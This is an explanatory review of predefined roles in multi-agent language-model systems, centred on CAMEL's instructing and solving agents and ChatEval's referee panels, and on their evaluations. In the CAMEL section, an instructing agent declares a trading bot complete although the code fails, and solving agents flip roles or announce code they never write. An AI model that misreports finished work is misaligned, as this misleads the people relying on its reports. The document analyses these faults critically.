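# Predefined roles in multi-agent language-model systems, and tasks that need skills no role covers

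## Agents, roles and what is fixed in advance

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of programs, each driven by a language model, that exchange messages to finish a task together. The designer commonly gives each program, or agent, a role before work starts, such as programmer, critic or scientist. Well-known examples from 2023 are CAMEL, in which two agents complete a task by talking to each other, and ChatEval, in which a panel of agents judges written answers. Choosing roles in advance requires predicting which skills the task will need, and the task may turn out to need a skill that no role covers.

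A language model on its own only continues text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a model that ordinary software calls in a loop, with its own instructions, its own message history and sometimes tools. In their graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the model's reply, carries out any action the reply specifies, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. A run is one attempt at one task, from first message to final output.

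Most agents start from a system prompt, which is text that the harness places before the conversation and that applies throughout. The role prompt, usually part of the system prompt, is the text that specifies who the agent should act as and what its duties are.

Suppose a firm wants a program that reads a folder of invoices and adds up what the firm owes each supplier. Somebody sets up two agents on the same model, as follows.

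| | Programmer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity and duties | A Python programmer who writes the code | A careful tester who looks for wrong totals |
| Tools | Read text files, write files, run code | Read text files, run code |
| Place in the order of work | Goes first, then revises once after the tester's report | Goes second |
| Whom it may address | The tester | The programmer |

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) represents role assignment as a function, z = ρ(a), which takes an agent a and returns its role z. Systems differ in what a role contains and in when the assignment is fixed.

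### What a role can fix

The four rows of the table can be separated, and papers use the word "role" for different combinations of them. For van Duijn and colleagues, a role consists of a persona, an objective and an interaction protocol. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves out personality and defines a role as a set of permissions, which determine the shared records an agent may read or write and the messages it may send. Three of the paper's agents have the same role, extracting evidence, but each runs on a different model. Only a fourth agent may write the agreed record, and a controller then either issues an action or abstains.

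An agent's stated identity is the easiest part of its role to vary. ChatEval's referees share one prompt template and differ by a description of a few sentences. Tools take more work to set up because someone has to connect them, and they determine what an agent can do rather than how it talks. An agent's place in the order of work matters most in software pipelines such as MetaGPT, where a product-manager agent writes the requirements, an architect agent turns them into a design, and engineer agents write the code.

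Either the prompt or the harness can set which other agents an agent may address or instruct. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) puts the sentence "Never instruct me!" in one agent's prompt because, according to the project's documentation, CAMEL-AI, the agent that should have followed instructions suddenly began giving them in some conversations. A model may stop following its prompt, whereas a harness that delivers the tester's messages only to the programmer enforces that limit whatever the model does. Similarly, an agent whose prompt forbids editing files may still edit one if the harness allows it.

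Mixing the four together also confounds experiments. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common coding habit of assigning roles from a list in the order the agents are created. A researcher who changes the connections between agents may then also change which agent holds which role, and cannot tell which change affected the score. The paper proposes a registry of ten agent types, each with a fixed pattern of model calls, a set of tools and default prompts. It also keeps the assignment of roles to positions the same for every method being compared.

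Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, make the related complaint that most frameworks do not separate who is on the team, how its members align and which procedure combines their work. They separated these and varied only the label "accountable" while holding the procedure constant. Moving the label changed the outcome only where the procedure passed the final product through the accountable agent, and then only because a different model did the work. The best placement of the label reversed between model families. The samples were small and Chen and colleagues present the result as tentative, but it fits the view that a role title has little effect unless it comes with a difference in the procedure or the model.

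### Before every task, before one task, or during the run

A predefined role is one that somebody writes or chooses before a run starts and that stays the same throughout the run. This definition covers two quite different practices.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same five predefined referees for all tasks: a member of the general public, a critic, a news author, a psychologist and a scientist. Their descriptions are modelled on earlier work about judging summaries, and some of the wording still reflects that task. The news author has to check consistency with "the original article", although one of the two benchmarks consists of open-ended questions, such as how to deal with stress, that come with no article. This mismatch does not cause a failure, but it illustrates what happens when a role is reused for a task it was not written for.

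In CAMEL, the user picks two roles for each task. The paper's example is a program that trades shares, for which the user names a Python programmer and a stock trader. The user does not need to know how to build the program, only which two occupations might be able to build it together. The role names go into a standard template, and people write no more prompts once the agents start exchanging messages. To generate conversations in bulk, Li and colleagues had a model list the roles and then invent tasks to suit each pair, so a mismatch between role and task is unlikely.

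Other systems settle roles during the run. *Aime* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that hands each piece of work to a component called an actor factory. The factory chooses bundles of tools, such as web search or file handling, writes a persona, fetches relevant background notes and starts a new agent with them. A role that a model writes after seeing the task is a generated role, and one that an agent picks for itself as the work proceeds is a self-chosen role. *Roles with Rails* (2026) compares systems of this kind and distinguishes changes to a role that persist into later tasks from those that last only until the current task ends.

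Qi and colleagues call the two broad approaches static and dynamic role allocation. Static allocation fixes ρ before execution, usually through hand-written templates. Under dynamic allocation, agents select or adjust their roles in response to the task. Static teams are simpler to coordinate because everyone's responsibilities are clear from the start, but this also makes them rigid. Dynamic teams can reorganise, but their agents must do extra work to keep assessing the state of the task, the available resources and one another's roles.

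Choosing which agent receives a task is separate from choosing when roles become final. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts assignment by role label, which is predictable but awkward when a task spans several roles, with assignment by assessed capability, which needs a register of what each agent can do and a way of matching tasks to it. The invoice team could keep its two roles permanently and still assign work by either method. The guide also lists reasons for reassigning roles during a long run: uneven workloads, recent performance, new requirements and the failure of an agent whose duties another agent must cover.

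Papers use the label "predefined" for different things. Van Duijn and colleagues describe CAMEL's two agents as having "predefined roles", and *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) classifies role-playing systems of its type under predefined roles and fixed workflows. In *MASTER*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead place CAMEL among the "open" frameworks, because they sort systems by how agents join and communicate, and CAMEL's conversation is free compared with a software pipeline. Their "predefined" group even includes AutoAgents, which generates its agents automatically and which Qi and colleagues classify as dynamic. These labels can conflict because a team can have fixed roles and a loose conversation, or newly written roles and a strict procedure. CAMEL and ChatEval both use predefined roles if the term means roles that exist before the run and do not change during it.

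### Why designers copied human teams

Multi-agent systems are modelled on the division of labour among people. Qi and colleagues compare them to cooperation in human societies. They also argue that splitting the work is practical, because one agent that must do everything ends up with conflicting instructions, competing objectives and a crowded context (the text the model can take into account at once). MetaGPT follows the human model more closely, turning the standard operating procedures of software teams into sequences of prompts.

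ChatEval borrowed from a different human practice. Evaluations of written text often use several annotators because a single judge can be biased or unstable, and Chan and colleagues hoped that agents with different personas would likewise notice different things. Li and colleagues wanted chat models to need less human guidance. In 2023, a person had to keep guiding the conversation, and someone with no trading expertise would struggle to guide a model through building a trading program. With a second agent giving the instructions, the person only had to supply an idea and two job titles.

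These motives were sensible for the models of the time, but the analogy is weak because a human architect has to retrain to become an analyst. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that a language-model agent can make the same switch without retraining, so a fixed role imposes a human limitation that the agent doesn't have. This argument is strong for an agent's stated identity but weaker for its tools and permissions, since an agent that cannot write files still can't after its role description changes. The paper also reports its worst results from agents with near-total autonomy, and its best from agents that had some freedom within a sequential procedure.

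Van Duijn and colleagues warn that human terms like "teamwork" and "discussion" suggest more than the simulation may contain. When a team of agents scores well, the cause may be the collaboration, the procedure, the wording of the prompts or just the extra computation that several agents use. A single-agent baseline helps check this by giving one agent the same task and, ideally, the same tools and token budget. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

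### Skill gaps

A skill gap is something a task needs that no role's instructions, tools or place in the procedure provide for. The invoice team has one if half the invoices are photographs and neither agent has a tool that reads images. It has another if some invoices are in Swiss francs and neither agent's instructions mention converting currencies, so the program adds francs to euros. There is also a gap if the programmer introduces an error while revising and it goes unnoticed because the procedure ends before the tester sees the second version.

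In each of these cases, the gap may lie outside the model. CAMEL's experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo for both agents, and each ChatEval panel used only GPT-4 or only ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues call such teams homogeneous because their members have the same underlying abilities and differ mainly in their prompts. Calling an agent a tax lawyer or a programmer does not change what the model knows, though it may change which part of that knowledge appears in an answer. The invoice programmer could very probably write the currency conversion if asked, so that gap is a fault in the instructions. The photographs require a new tool, and the untested revision requires another step in the procedure.

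Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge a task needs, such as the contents of a regulation that came into force after its training. Every agent built on that model then lacks it too, and adding a specialist agent does not help unless it has a search tool, a document or a different model.

Shi and colleagues point out that a team with predefined roles and toolkits may lack the capabilities an unforeseen task demands. They give this as their reason for building *Aime*, but do not count how often it happens. They also describe a failure that can look similar. Many teams have a coordinator, an agent that divides the work and assigns it to the others using descriptions of what each can do. If a description is incomplete, the work may go to the wrong agent even though a suitable one is available. Fixing this requires correcting the description rather than adding a role.

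## How CAMEL pairs an instructing agent with a solving agent

CAMEL needs no coordinator because its team has only two agents, and one always instructs the other. Li and colleagues call the instructing agent the "AI user" and the solving agent the "AI assistant". In the share-trading example, the stock trader instructs and the Python programmer solves. Neither has tools, so they can only write messages to each other.

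### From an idea to a finished program

The user supplies a one-line idea, such as developing a trading bot for the stock market. A third agent, the task specifier, turns it into a concrete task. Its prompt contains the idea, both occupations, a word limit, and an instruction to make the idea more specific and imaginative. In this example, it proposed a bot that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a particular stock and trades on the results. Li and colleagues added this step because chat models usually need a concrete task.

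The task specifier can fit the task to the chosen roles, but it can't suggest different ones. It also makes decisions that arguably belong to the trader. For example, it chose the strategy of trading on social-media sentiment before the trader had sent a message.

The harness then gives each agent its role prompt, and the conversation begins. The trader first told the programmer to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis (classifying text as positive or negative) and for trading. The programmer listed the libraries and the commands to install them. Over the next turns, the trader asked for Twitter credentials, a function that rates a single tweet, another that averages many ratings, price lookups, a rule for buying and selling, and a function that sends orders to a broker. Finally, it asked for a function that combines these steps. The programmer wrote a loop that runs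 once a minute, and the trader declared the task complete.

Most of these instructions would come more naturally from a programmer than from a trader. One concerns the cost of a trade including fees, but none involves limiting losses or testing against past prices, even though the programmer had written a function to fetch those prices.

The finished program also doesn't work. The programmer gave the same name to two functions, one that decides whether to buy and one that places the order. In Python the later definition replaces the earlier one. If the code is run in the order it appears, the main loop passes three values to a function that requires seven, and Python stops with an error. Neither agent could run the code, and the trader accepted it as it was.

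### The message equations

Li and colleagues write the conversation as four equations. The solving agent, A, is a language model F₁ given the assistant's role prompt, P_A. The instructing agent, U, is a language model F₂ given the user's role prompt, P_U. The two models could differ, but in the experiments both were gpt-3.5-turbo. At step t, U gives the instruction Iₜ and A responds with the solution Sₜ. Mₜ is the history of all instructions and solutions so far.

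(1) Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

(2) Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

(3) Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

(4) Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

In the trading example, I₀ is the instruction to install the libraries and S₀ is the reply with the commands. M₀ contains just that pair. The trader reads M₀ and writes I₁, an instruction to import the libraries (equation 2). The programmer reads M₀ and I₁ and writes S₁ (equation 3). The harness adds the new pair to the history (equation 4), and the cycle repeats.

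Both agents read the entire history on every turn, so the total amount of text they process grows with the square of the conversation's length. In the equations, U and A take only the role prompts, which contain the task, and earlier messages as input. No term represents a file, a search result or the output of a program.

This caused trouble in practice. In one case, an instructing agent told its partner to book a meeting in its calendar. The solving agent asked for access to the calendar, and the instructing agent answered that, as an AI language model, it had none. Exchanges like this made the agents lose track of their instructions. To fix this, Li and colleagues proposed connecting agents to real tools. They demonstrated the idea with an agent that wrote code to call an image generator and drew six members of the camel family.

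### What the prompts contain

A run starts with three prompts, which Li and colleagues call "inception prompts", one for the task specifier and one for each agent in the pair. The two role prompts are nearly the same, with the roles reversed. They name each occupation, such as stock trader, but don't describe what someone in that job knows or how they work. The rest of the template states the task and sets rules for the conversation.

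Li and colleagues wrote many of those rules in response to faults they observed. The table covers the prompts for AI Society, their dataset of conversations on general tasks.

| Rule | Applies to | Fault or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Remember both roles, never swap them and never give instructions | Solving agent | Role flipping, in which the solving agent takes over and its partner starts to obey |
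| Begin with "Solution:" and give a specific answer with examples | Solving agent | Empty promises, such as announcing a script without writing it |
| End each solution with "Next request." | Solving agent | A conversation that stalls after an answer |
| Decline an instruction for physical, moral or legal reasons, or for lack of capability, and explain why | Solving agent | Harmful, false or misleading answers |
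| Give one instruction at a time, either with an accompanying input or with none | Instructing agent | Keeps instructions and solutions in a form suitable for training other models |
| Continue until the task is complete, then send only a fixed end marker | Instructing agent | Endless thanks and goodbyes |

Li and colleagues also saw solving agents repeat an instruction instead of carrying it out. One agent, asked to design an exercise that helps actors take direction, sent the request back word for word. The paper doesn't link this fault to a particular rule, though the demand for a specific solution is the most relevant. In some of the endless goodbyes, the agents remarked that they were stuck in a loop but carried on, because nothing in their roles allowed them to end the program.

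The prompts also require the instructing agent to give instructions and not ask questions. In the version for programming tasks, the solving agent may not ask questions either, because Li and colleagues had found that questions could lead to role flipping, so a programmer who lacks a necessary fact can't ask for it. Only the rule about declining deals with a skill gap. If the solving agent declines, the instructing agent can only rephrase, move on or stop, and neither agent can bring in a third role.

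To test how much the rules mattered, Li and colleagues removed most of them, keeping the occupations, the task, the ban on flipping roles and the end marker. GPT-4 compared the solutions from the full and reduced prompts, preferring those from the full prompts on 75% of tasks and those from the reduced prompts on 25%. Both versions named the same occupations, so the difference came from the rules of conversation.

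The rules reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. AI Society conversations most often stopped because the solving agent gave an instruction, which its prompt forbids. Removing the required opening and closing phrases made this less common and let more conversations reach the end marker, but it also produced more empty promises. Adding an agent that planned subtasks in advance had the same mixed effect.

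### When a conversation stops

The harness ends a conversation under any of five conditions:

- The instructing agent sends the end marker.
- The instructing agent gives no instruction for three rounds.
- The solving agent gives an instruction.
- Either agent reaches gpt-3.5-turbo's token limit.
- The conversation reaches 40 messages.

Only the end marker relates to whether the task is finished, and it is based on the instructing agent's opinion, which can be wrong, as the trading bot shows. In the dataset of programming conversations, the token limit was the most common reason for stopping, because replies containing code are long. Few conversations in either dataset reached 40 messages. The cap was mainly there to limit cost, since a pair that kept thanking each other could otherwise make thousands of model calls and run up a bill of hundreds of dollars.

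Li and colleagues also describe an optional critic, either a person or another agent, that helps steer the conversation. In their example, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student write a research proposal. Each offers several messages per turn, and a professor picks one. The critic's prompt requires it to choose one of the options, so it can reject a weak suggestion only if a better one is available.

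For work that needs more than two roles, Li and colleagues suggest running pairs in sequence. The trader could first work out a plan with a technical lead, who would then instruct the programmer. In a sample run, the first conversation covered loss limits, position sizes and testing on past prices, all missing from the original trading bot. These additions may have come from the extra role or from the task of producing a plan. Li and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements on a set of tasks, and a person still had to know that the job called for a technical lead.

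### The 2023 evaluation

Li and colleagues evaluated CAMEL on 100 randomly chosen AI Society tasks and 100 programming tasks from their Code dataset. They compared CAMEL's solution to each task with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo. People judged only the AI Society tasks, because code is hard to assess without running it. They saw the two answers side by side without knowing the source of either. GPT-4 scored each answer in both sets of tasks.

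| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL better | Single answer better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People, 453 votes | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The CAMEL paper also tested a somewhat stronger baseline, in which gpt-3.5-turbo was told to think step by step. GPT-4 still rated CAMEL better on 68% of tasks and the baseline better on 28%.

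These margins are large, but the comparison favoured CAMEL in several ways. A CAMEL run produces a long conversation rather than an answer, so GPT-4 first turned each conversation into a finished solution. Li and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it could take in more text, and the rewriting usefully hid which answer came from a conversation. But GPT-4 was considerably stronger than gpt-3.5-turbo, and it did not rewrite the baseline's answers, so voters were comparing GPT-4's prose with gpt-3.5-turbo's. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to rely purely on the conversation, but they also asked for a full and detailed solution, and GPT-4 could have improved the organisation or corrected mistakes. When GPT-4 acted as judge, it was comparing its own text with the baseline's.

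The baseline also had only one attempt, while CAMEL's agents could exchange up to 40 messages. A single agent prompted to continue after each reply might have closed much of the gap. Longer conversations gave GPT-4 more material for the solution, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may favour longer answers even when they aren't better.

A fairer test would have had GPT-4 rewrite both answers and given the baseline as many tokens as the pair. It would also have included a pair without occupations to test whether the occupations contributed anything. The evaluation supports only the conclusion that people preferred a long exchange between two gpt-3.5-turbo agents, written up by GPT-4, to one unaided reply from gpt-3.5-turbo.

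CAMEL's answer could also look better than the single answer without completing the task. In one published comparison, a doctor and an artist had to create medical illustrations of the digestive system. CAMEL's solution listed the organs and common disorders but contained no illustration and no plan for one, while the single answer mostly restated the task. Another task asked for a tool that suggests cuts in film footage. CAMEL supplied scripts that split a video into frames, reassemble it and detect faces, but told the reader to develop them further to get the suggested cuts. The single answer gave only general steps.

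### Tasks written to fit the roles

A further limitation of the evaluation, and one that matters more for predefined roles, is that its tasks were written to suit the roles. To build AI Society, Li and colleagues had a model list 50 roles for the solving agent and 50 for the instructing agent, giving 2,500 possible pairs. The model then wrote ten tasks for each pair, which made 25,000 conversations in all. Its prompt asked for tasks that the solving role could help the instructing role achieve. The task specifier, which also had both role names in its prompt, then made each task more detailed.

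The lists include a zoologist as a solving agent and a truck driver as an instructing agent, and even that pair received ten tasks devised for it. In the Code dataset, a programmer helped someone who worked in one of 50 fields, and the tasks were likewise written to suit the field and the programming language.

People who use such a system normally start with a task and must guess which roles it needs. The evaluation doesn't test what happens when they guess wrong. Li and colleagues could have tested this by swapping tasks between pairs, for example by assigning the doctor and artist's illustrations to an accountant and a pilot. Any drop in scores would have indicated how much a poor choice of roles lowers performance. Without such a test, the 76.3% figure applies only to roles that fit the task.

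The conversations also served as training data, which explains the strict format for instructions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the AI Society and Code conversations together with 50,000 mathematics problems and 60,000 science problems. GPT-4 had written and solved those problems without any conversation between roles. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the fine-tuned model solved 14.0% at the first attempt, compared with 10.5% for the original LLaMA-7B and 69.4% for gpt-3.5-turbo. Unlike the preference votes, these tests check correctness, but they were run on a single model trained on a mixture of data, so the scores don't measure how well the pair works.

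### What the project does now

CAMEL has since grown into a general framework for building agents. CAMEL-AI, the open-source community that maintains it, has more than 100 researchers and advertises simulations of up to a million agents. Its tutorial *Develop Trading Bot with Role Playing* still pairs a trader with a programmer and keeps many of the original rules, with GPT-4o mini as the default model and a limit of ten turns.

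For larger tasks, the project now offers a different design with a coordinator, a task planner and any number of workers, announced in CAMEL-AI's *We have added the Workforce module* (2024). The planner divides the task into subtasks, and the coordinator assigns each one according to the workers' descriptions and tools. The current guide, CAMEL-AI's *Workforce*, includes the original pair as one type of worker and recommends it for brainstorming, debate and looking at a topic from several perspectives. The usual worker is a single agent with its own tools. Agents can also have a tool for asking a person questions, which the 2023 pair lacked.

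Workforce no longer depends entirely on predefined roles. If a subtask fails, the system can retry it, revise it or split it further. If tasks fail repeatedly, it can also create a new worker during the run, according to CAMEL-AI's reference documentation, *Camel.societies.workforce.workforce*. Unless the designer provides a template, the new worker gets tools for web search, running code and structured thinking, which would help if the team lacked a programmer but not if it lacked an image reader. These remedies also work only if the failure is detected. A model evaluates the quality of results, and it could accept a broken program just as the trader did.

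Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, tested Workforce on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require searching the web, reading files, interpreting images or writing code. With GPT-4o and the same tools in all three setups, a single agent answered 37.58% of the questions correctly, CAMEL's original pair answered 54.55% and Workforce answered 60.61%.

This is better evidence for the pair than the 2023 evaluation, because the questions have known answers and came from an outside benchmark rather than from a prompt that fitted tasks to roles. The pair scored 17 percentage points higher than a single agent with identical tools, which suggests that having one agent direct another was useful with GPT-4o. This result doesn't show whether the occupations mattered, and the extra messages could account for some of the gain.

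Workforce's smaller lead over the pair is less certain. Hu and colleagues gave Workforce with GPT-4o three attempts per question, a method that usually counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. In describing their setup, they don't say how many attempts the pair or the single agent had. Workforce with GPT-4o also scored only about 43%, less than the original pair, when the planner could not revise its plan after a failure. It scored about 60% when the planner could do so twice.

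The pair's accuracy fell from 62.3% on questions needing one ability to 34.6% on those needing three or more, while Workforce's stayed roughly steady. Both had the same tools, so a missing tool can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues attribute it to Workforce's specialised workers, which each handle a narrow subtask. Each worker also receives only its own subtask and brief results from earlier ones, whereas each agent in the pair receives the full history Mₜ on every turn. The shorter history might explain part of the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of specialisation.

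The Workforce team in this experiment had three predefined workers: one for the web, one for documents and media, and one for reasoning and code. When a subtask failed, the planner wrote new subtasks for the same three workers. The results therefore support using a few broad roles with replanning, but the experiment didn't test whether a worker created during the run can fill a skill gap.

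## How ChatEval's panel of referees reaches a verdict

ChatEval's referees compare answers that other models have already written, whereas CAMEL's two agents write a solution together. The referees read a question and two answers, discuss them, and decide which answer is better or declare a tie. Chan and colleagues wanted these verdicts to match human ones, so they measured how often the panel agreed with people.

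### The questions and the human verdicts

The main test has 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the questions fall into nine categories, including common sense, role play, writing, coding and mathematics.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, supplied the human verdicts. Three of them independently marked each pair of answers as a win, a tie or a loss, and the majority view became the reference verdict. On average, each annotator agreed with the majority on only 71.7% of questions, even though their own vote counted towards it, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target for a model.

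Wang and colleagues also found that the order of the answers affects models' verdicts. Swapping the two answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions and ChatGPT's on 66. To correct for this, they had the models judge each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. Chan and colleagues applied this kind of correction to both single agents and panels.

### One template, five referees

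The referees share a prompt template that contains the question, both answers, and instructions to give each answer a score from 1 to 10, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Each referee is also told that other referees have the same task and that it should discuss the task with them before making a final judgement. The template ends with slots for the discussion so far, the role description and the referee's name. The single-agent baseline uses the same template without the discussion and the role.

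| Referee | Concerns in the description | Instruction for the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| General public | "The story" and updates on "the investigation" | Think critically and choose the better answer |
| Critic | Fluent, clear and well-worded "summary writing" | Question the others' judgement and offer an alternative if the answers are level |
| News author | Consistency with "the original article" | Help the others decide |
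| Psychologist | Human behaviour and mental processes | Help the others decide |
| Scientist | Scientific method, critical thinking and problem-solving | Help the others decide |

Few runs use all five. The default is a panel of two referees who each speak twice.

### Three speaking orders

ChatEval offers three ways to run the discussion. Let N be the number of referees and Hₙ the history that referee n can read. In each round, referee n writes a message hₙ = Dₙ(Hₙ), where Dₙ is the model with that referee's prompt. The three procedures differ in when and how the messages enter the histories:

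1. In one-by-one order, referee 1 writes h₁, and the software adds it to the other histories before referee 2 starts. Each later speaker has therefore read everything said so far.
2. In simultaneous talk, all N referees write before anyone sees a new message. The software then updates every history at once: Hₙ ← Hₙ + (h₁, …, h_N).
3. In simultaneous talk with a summariser, an extra model S condenses the round first: Hₙ ← Hₙ + S(h₁, …, h_N).

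The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds. With three referees and two rounds, the first two procedures use six model calls and the third uses eight.

The paper's pseudocode for one-by-one order seems to contain an error. It passes messages only to later speakers, so the first referee would never read the others' messages. In the published example, however, the first referee replies to the other two in the second round.

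### From discussion to verdict

The referees do not have to agree. If they choose between the answers, the software takes a majority vote, and if they give scores, it takes the average.

In the published example, two assistants have answered a question about dealing with stress, and their advice is nearly the same. Alice speaks first and slightly prefers the second answer because it has more detail. Bob points out that the first is more concise, and Carol considers them equally valuable. In the second round Alice keeps to her preference, while Bob and Carol find it hard to call one answer better. The panel's verdict is a tie, which matches the human one.

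The choice between voting and averaging could have changed this result. By majority vote, the result is a tie, since two referees chose a tie and only one chose the second answer. But if Bob and Carol had each scored the two answers equally and Alice had given the second answer one extra point, the second answer would have won on average. The default panel has only two referees, so any disagreement leaves no majority, and the paper does not explain which rule settles such cases.

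### The results on 80 questions

The table gives the published percentages as numbers of questions. It also includes a method from Wang and colleagues that has neither roles nor discussion. They asked one model to judge each pair of answers six times, three times in each order, with an explanation each time, and averaged the scores.

| Model | Set-up | Agreement with people | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
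| ChatGPT | One agent | 53.8% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | Two referees, identical roles | 53.8% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | Two referees, different roles | 60.0% | 48 |
| ChatGPT | Six judgements, no roles | 58.7% | 47 |
| GPT-4 | One agent | 61.3% | 49 |
| GPT-4 | Two referees, different roles | 63.8% | 51 |
| GPT-4 | Six judgements, no roles | 62.5% | 50 |

The panel with identical roles did no better than one agent, so Chan and colleagues concluded that different roles are essential. But that conclusion depends on five questions. With either model, the panel also beat repeated sampling by only one question.

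The paper reports no significance test for these gains, so the one here is an original calculation from its percentages. Both set-ups judged the same 80 questions, so the test considers only those that one set-up got right and the other got wrong. Chan and colleagues do not say how many there were, but the net gain of five sets a limit. In the best case for the panel, exactly five verdicts changed between right and wrong, and all five changed in its favour. If the two set-ups were equally good, each change would be like a coin toss. The probability that all five would go the same way, in either direction, is

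p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

For the first comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the panel had corrected ten verdicts and spoiled five, p would be about 0.30. For GPT-4, the best case is two changed verdicts, which gives p = 0.5. The comparison between identical and different roles has the same counts as the first, 43 and 48, so its p-value is also at least 0.0625. Different roles may still have helped, but 80 questions are too few to show it.

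The identical-role test also changed how the referees had to discuss, not just their roles. Its prompt describes each referee only as an annotator, whereas the varied descriptions include instructions such as questioning the others' judgement. A fairer test would give every annotator the critic's instructions too.

### Speaking order, panel size and extra turns

With three ChatGPT referees and two rounds, one-by-one order produced 48 correct verdicts. The two forms of simultaneous talk each produced 44, only one more than a single agent. One-by-one order may help because a referee can read the previous speaker's message and respond to it, although the difference is again only four questions.

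Accuracy rose with panel size, reaching 62.5% (50 correct verdicts) with three and four referees, then fell with five. Each added referee brought both a new role and another vote, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Panels of three or four identical referees would have provided the missing comparison.

The two experiments also give different results for three referees who speak one by one for two rounds, 60.0% in one and 62.5% in the other. Different choices of roles might explain the gap. It amounts to two questions, as large as GPT-4's entire gain from having a panel.

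Longer discussions brought no clear improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that the growing history makes the models perform worse.

### Scores that fell on Topical-Chat

In the second benchmark, Topical-Chat, judges score replies rather than choose between two answers. Six systems each replied to 60 conversations, and people rated the replies on several qualities. The table shows Spearman correlations, which measure how closely a judge's ranking follows the human ranking. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

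| Quality | ChatGPT, one agent | ChatGPT, panel | GPT-4, one agent | GPT-4, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.532 | 0.630 |
| Coherence | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.619 |
| Engagingness | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Groundedness | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.544 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.684 |

With the panel, average scores rose by about 1% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, but three of the eight individual scores fell. ChatGPT became worse at judging naturalness and coherence, and GPT-4 became worse at judging groundedness, or how well a reply uses the facts supplied with the conversation.

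Later descriptions have exaggerated this gain. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of model-based judging, puts ChatEval's improvement over single-agent prompting at roughly 10–16%. Those figures match the panel's lead over G-Eval, a separate scoring method that also uses GPT-4. The panel's lead over a single GPT-4 agent with the same template is much smaller.

### Roles written for news summaries

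*Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2023) contains the original descriptions of the general public, the critic and the news author, written for judging summaries of news articles. The phrase "looking for updates on the investigation" may come from one of the paper's example articles, about an FBI reward in a missing-person case. The paper also used the phrase for an article about an interview after a celebrity defamation trial, where it was already out of place.

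ChatEval kept the phrase for questions that involve no investigation. A referee that follows its role description closely has nothing to look for in an answer about stress, a sorting function or an equation. The news author has no article to check, and the critic's attention to wording is little help in judging whether a program works. None of the five referees is a programmer or a mathematician, and none has a tool for running code.

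Models can often work around a bad role description. In the stress example, Carol begins by discussing how consistent both answers are "with the question". If Carol has the news author's role, which the example does not state, the model sensibly replaced the missing article with the question. But if a role works only when the model reinterprets it, it is hard to credit the role for the result. Chan and colleagues report accuracy overall but not by category, so their results can't show whether the panel did worse on coding questions than on everyday ones.

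Wu and colleagues also had a model write four additional roles for each article, such as fans of the people in the story, a step that ChatEval left out. Removing these roles lowered the average correlation with human judgements from 0.761 to 0.705, which suggests that fitting some roles to the text was useful. Removing the three fixed roles instead lowered it to 0.683, so the general descriptions also helped with the task they were written for.

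### What equal votes do with an unsuitable referee

ChatEval gives every referee's vote the same weight, regardless of who is best suited to the question. Suppose a scientist, a critic and a news author compare two programs, and the better-presented one has a bug. The scientist notices the bug, but the other two prefer the clearer explanation, so the broken program wins by two votes to one. The template has no option to abstain. The only protection is the discussion before the vote, when the scientist may persuade the others.

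Discussion can also increase the influence of an unhelpful role. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of judges on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries, using six models. One judge was told to be strict and assume the text had flaws, and the other was told to be lenient. They read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The final score was the simple average of the two judges' scores.

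Human raters gave the essays an average of 3.49 out of 5. The strict judge alone gave 2.73 and the lenient judge alone about 3.57, so a plain average would have been about 3.15. After discussion, the pair's average was only 2.90. The lenient judge had shifted more than the strict one, and weighting their final scores equally could not correct for that.

The strict and lenient pair was also less accurate than one judge. Its root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes more weight) was 0.935 points on the essays, compared with 0.644 for a single judge and 0.733 for two judges with the same neutral role. This is the opposite of ChatEval's finding that different roles beat identical ones. The effect varied by model, and for two of the six the pair did about as well on essays as one judge. ChatEval's roles are less opposed than strict and lenient, so this problem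 may affect its panels less.

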